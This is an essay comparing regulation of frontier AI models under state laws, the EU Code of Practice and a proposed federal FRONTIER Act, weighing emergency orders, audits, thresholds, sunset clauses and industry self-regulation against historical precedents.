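### The state laws

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The larger ones must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They also have to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener and asked a group of experts for advice, which Wiener used to draft SB 53.

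California's SB 53 mostly lets companies decide what goes in their frameworks, but makes it an offense to break them. Companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53, so California could not enforce the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic weakened in February.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53, although it will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

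A reader in either state who finds something alarming in a company's report can take it to the attorney general, but has no right to a decision. The laws are fairly easy to change, though, since an ordinary majority in one legislature can strengthen or repeal them. Developers understandably dislike this, because a company could eventually face dozens of slightly different laws. Illinois had passed its own frontier bill by June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

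### What signing the European code gives a company

Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code between 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which some of the civil society groups considered privileged access.

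Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. A company that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission has promised signatories less paperwork. Meta has the same duties but must prove compliance in its own way. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

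The companies that helped shape the Code gained a recognized way to comply, but newcomers can sign on the same terms, so this does little to lock in their position. The bigger weakness is that the public can see little of the safety documentation. Most of it goes to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce a serious risk. A business that builds on somebody else's model has the right to file a formal complaint with the AI Office, but a hospital worried about an attack by the same model does not.

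### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, started with a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page discussion draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have written CAISI, the government's testing office, into law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.

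The sponsors then turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on July 23, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that senators were holding separate bipartisan talks in September, and that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

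The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a present danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. The power would cover training and internal use as well as release.

The secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger can't wait. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but also judges whether it does. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a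 written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it indefinitely with a new finding each time.

This procedure would have helped Anthropic when Commerce sent its letter in June. The order would have had to describe the conduct that worried the department and the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The public would have gained less, because the FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders and rescissions but not provisional ones, and the June controls lasted only 18 days.

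Access to the courts would have been worse under the bill. Legion LegalTech, the customer with employees in Canada, sued 11 days after Commerce sent its letter. Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on a constitutional claim. In the meantime, only the developer could ask for a hearing.

The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. This limit is much stronger than the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409, which applied only to that order. An official could still restrict a model by giving a different reason, such as keeping it from foreign users. A company can also agree to an unenforceable request, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-5.6.

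Outsiders would learn more about the companies than they do under SB 53. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department, give it unredacted records, and publish redacted versions of its reports, which would come at least twice a year. But only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so a journalist would have to persuade one of those officials to challenge the redaction.

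The bill differs most from the June draft on state law. The draft would have blocked state laws for three years, while the bill blocks only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but with no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill as targets, although the bill's wording, which bars states from imposing "new" obligations, might seem to spare existing laws.

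People who think the rules for frontier models are too weak can now lobby the California or New York legislature. If the bill passed, they would have to persuade both houses of Congress and usually the president. In exchange, the country would get a federal power to stop a dangerous model and better audits than any of the states require. That could be a good trade in 2027 but become a poor one by 2035 if Congress had lost interest.

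### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei wants a stricter law than the FRONTIER Act. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models. The government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk, under a procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

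Under the last two parts of the plan, a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further. This would leave outsiders more ways to change the rules than the FRONTIER Act does.

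David Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture". As VandeHei and Allen quote him, the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he had complained more specifically about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, according to his figures in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

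That objection to the threshold is fair, but it is weaker against safety legislation in general, because drafters can exempt small companies. In the FRONTIER Act, annual audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. Three audits at the $5 million each assumed earlier would cost such a company at most 1.5 percent of its AI spending, though up to 30 percent of its revenue. A company that can raise a billion dollars before it has many customers can probably afford the audits.

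Sacks's point about custom models has some merit even here. The bill counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a small company that adapts someone else's very large open model might qualify as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents, though not pay for audits. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence, but it may not want to exempt adapted models entirely, because safety advocates worry that users can remove the safeguards from models they download.

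In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Kahn (2026) answers an earlier version of the regulatory capture charge by arguing that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks also hasn't met Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since he has mainly shown that compliance costs money.

The parts about speed would be a better reason for suspicion, because if every company has to advance at the same moderate pace, the company in front tends to stay there. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But the waiting period delays whoever has the strongest model while rivals catch up. Whether the plan favors Anthropic therefore depends on details it leaves open, especially who would set the pace and whether a company that had fallen behind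 could move faster.

### The case for keeping things informal

Sacks would leave safety largely to developers. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he argued for disciplining companies through product liability rather than a system of approvals. Courts would judge actual harm, and officials wouldn't need to guess which models were dangerous.

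Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer made a broader argument in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018). They observed that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, and that American agencies already governed many new technologies through guidance, workshops and negotiated best practices. Officials can revise guidance in weeks, but a statute may remain in force long after its assumptions no longer hold, and companies that have paid to comply with it may defend it.

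Computing thresholds support this argument. An EU act that became law in 2024 set the line for the riskiest models at 10²⁵ operations, and by Sacks's figures that line was two orders of magnitude below the frontier two years later. Companies can also train smaller models that match older large ones, so the number of operations is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do.

Liability is a weaker substitute for regulation than it sounds. It works only if the victim can trace the harm to a model and the company can pay for it, and neither is certain if an AI system helps somebody start an epidemic. The threat of lawsuits encourages care beforehand, but a company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion disaster has no financial reason to prepare for a $500 billion one. The EU has chosen to have both regulation and liability, and its new strict liability rules for defective products,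 including software, start on December 9, 2026.

The argument for informality also depends on officials using a light touch when they have no rules to apply, which they did not do in June. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation told Politico his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Thierer and his coauthors are right that guidance adapts faster, but published agency guidance is very different from a phone call.

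### Sunset clauses and review dates

A sunset clause is one of several ways drafters can make power visible without making it permanent. It ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress put one in the 1978 law that created independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. Many Republicans turned against the law after the Iran-Contra investigation, and many Democrats did after Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. Congress let the law lapse in 1999, so its opponents did not need a majority to repeal it.

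Each deadline also gives lobbyists a new opening. Congress created a temporary tax credit for corporate research in 1981, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to keep lobbying for it, and legislators had a recurring reason to ask them for donations.

The evaluation program in a 2025 Senate bill on advanced AI would end within seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. An end date on safety duties is risky because companies could get rid of the duties just by preventing a vote. But if the FRONTIER Act's block on state laws had an end date, the states would get their powers back automatically, and companies that wanted to keep the block would have to offer something in return.

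Review dates take less effort and are easier to ignore. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 told each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency that a president had declared. Congress neglected this duty for decades, and the emergencies continued anyway. The FRONTIER Act's review would be harder to skip because officials must publish a decision on the coverage thresholds every two years. But they can only raise the thresholds. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, officials could report the problem but would have to wait for Congress to lower the thresholds.

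### Appeals by outsiders

In 1999, 19 private organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and they sued along with Massachusetts and other states. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that the agency had the power to act and had not given a lawful reason for refusing. People outside both the car industry and the government had forced an agency to justify doing nothing, but it took more than seven years.

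The FRONTIER Act includes a faster procedure, but only for developers. A developer that asks for an emergency order to be lifted is entitled to an answer within 14 days. Members of the public can report a safety incident confidentially, but officials don't have to review the report. Congress could let a hospital or a state government petition for an emergency order and receive a written answer within the same 14 days.

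This would take up officials' time, and companies would be tempted to file petitions against their rivals. As a partial remedy for repeated applications, the bill already lets the secretary summarily reject any that contain nothing new. The same rule could apply to petitions from outsiders.

### Separating the evaluator from the decision-maker

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane and train crashes but doesn't regulate airlines or railroads, so it can blame a regulator without defending its own earlier decisions. But others can ignore its advice. The board began recommending automatic systems to stop trains around 1970. Congress required them only after a collision killed 25 people in California in 2008, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020.

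Like Gyges, Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's outside evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, have no government penalties behind them. The FRONTIER Act would close some of this gap. A licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then act.

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. The FRONTIER Act tries to offset this by requiring officials to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. That gives verifiers a reason to write down every doubt. They would have less to fear from victims, because the bill makes them immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organizations might take the job without immunity, but with it, nearly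 the only person able to punish a lenient verifier could be an official who likes it.

### Broad standards in place of fixed thresholds

A broad standard avoids the problem of outdated thresholds, but someone must be willing to apply it. American banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision after 2010. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to treat most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose lighter rules. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the Fed concluded in its own review that the lighter approach had hindered supervision.

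The old threshold would have covered the bank, but the discretion that replaced part of it did not. In other years, that discretion might have spared dozens of safe banks a pointless expense. The FRONTIER Act combines a threshold with discretion. Size determines which developers need a verifier, and the verifier then applies a very broad standard: whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, so whoever licensed them would hold much of the real authority.

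### Recognizing rules that an industry wrote

Governments can also give official standing to rules that companies wrote for themselves, as the EU and California do to some extent. American stockbrokers have worked this way since a 1938 law let their association make and enforce rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The arrangement used the brokers' knowledge and saved the government money.

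In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted certain prices for many popular stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured the National Association of Securities Dealers for failing to police its own members, and the association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

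Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because they had a full record of the dealers' quotes, and the commission could act on it because it supervised the association. The European Commission has similar power over companies that sign the Code of Practice. But outside researchers can't do what Christie and Schultz did, because they would need the safety documents that signatories send to the AI Office in confidence.
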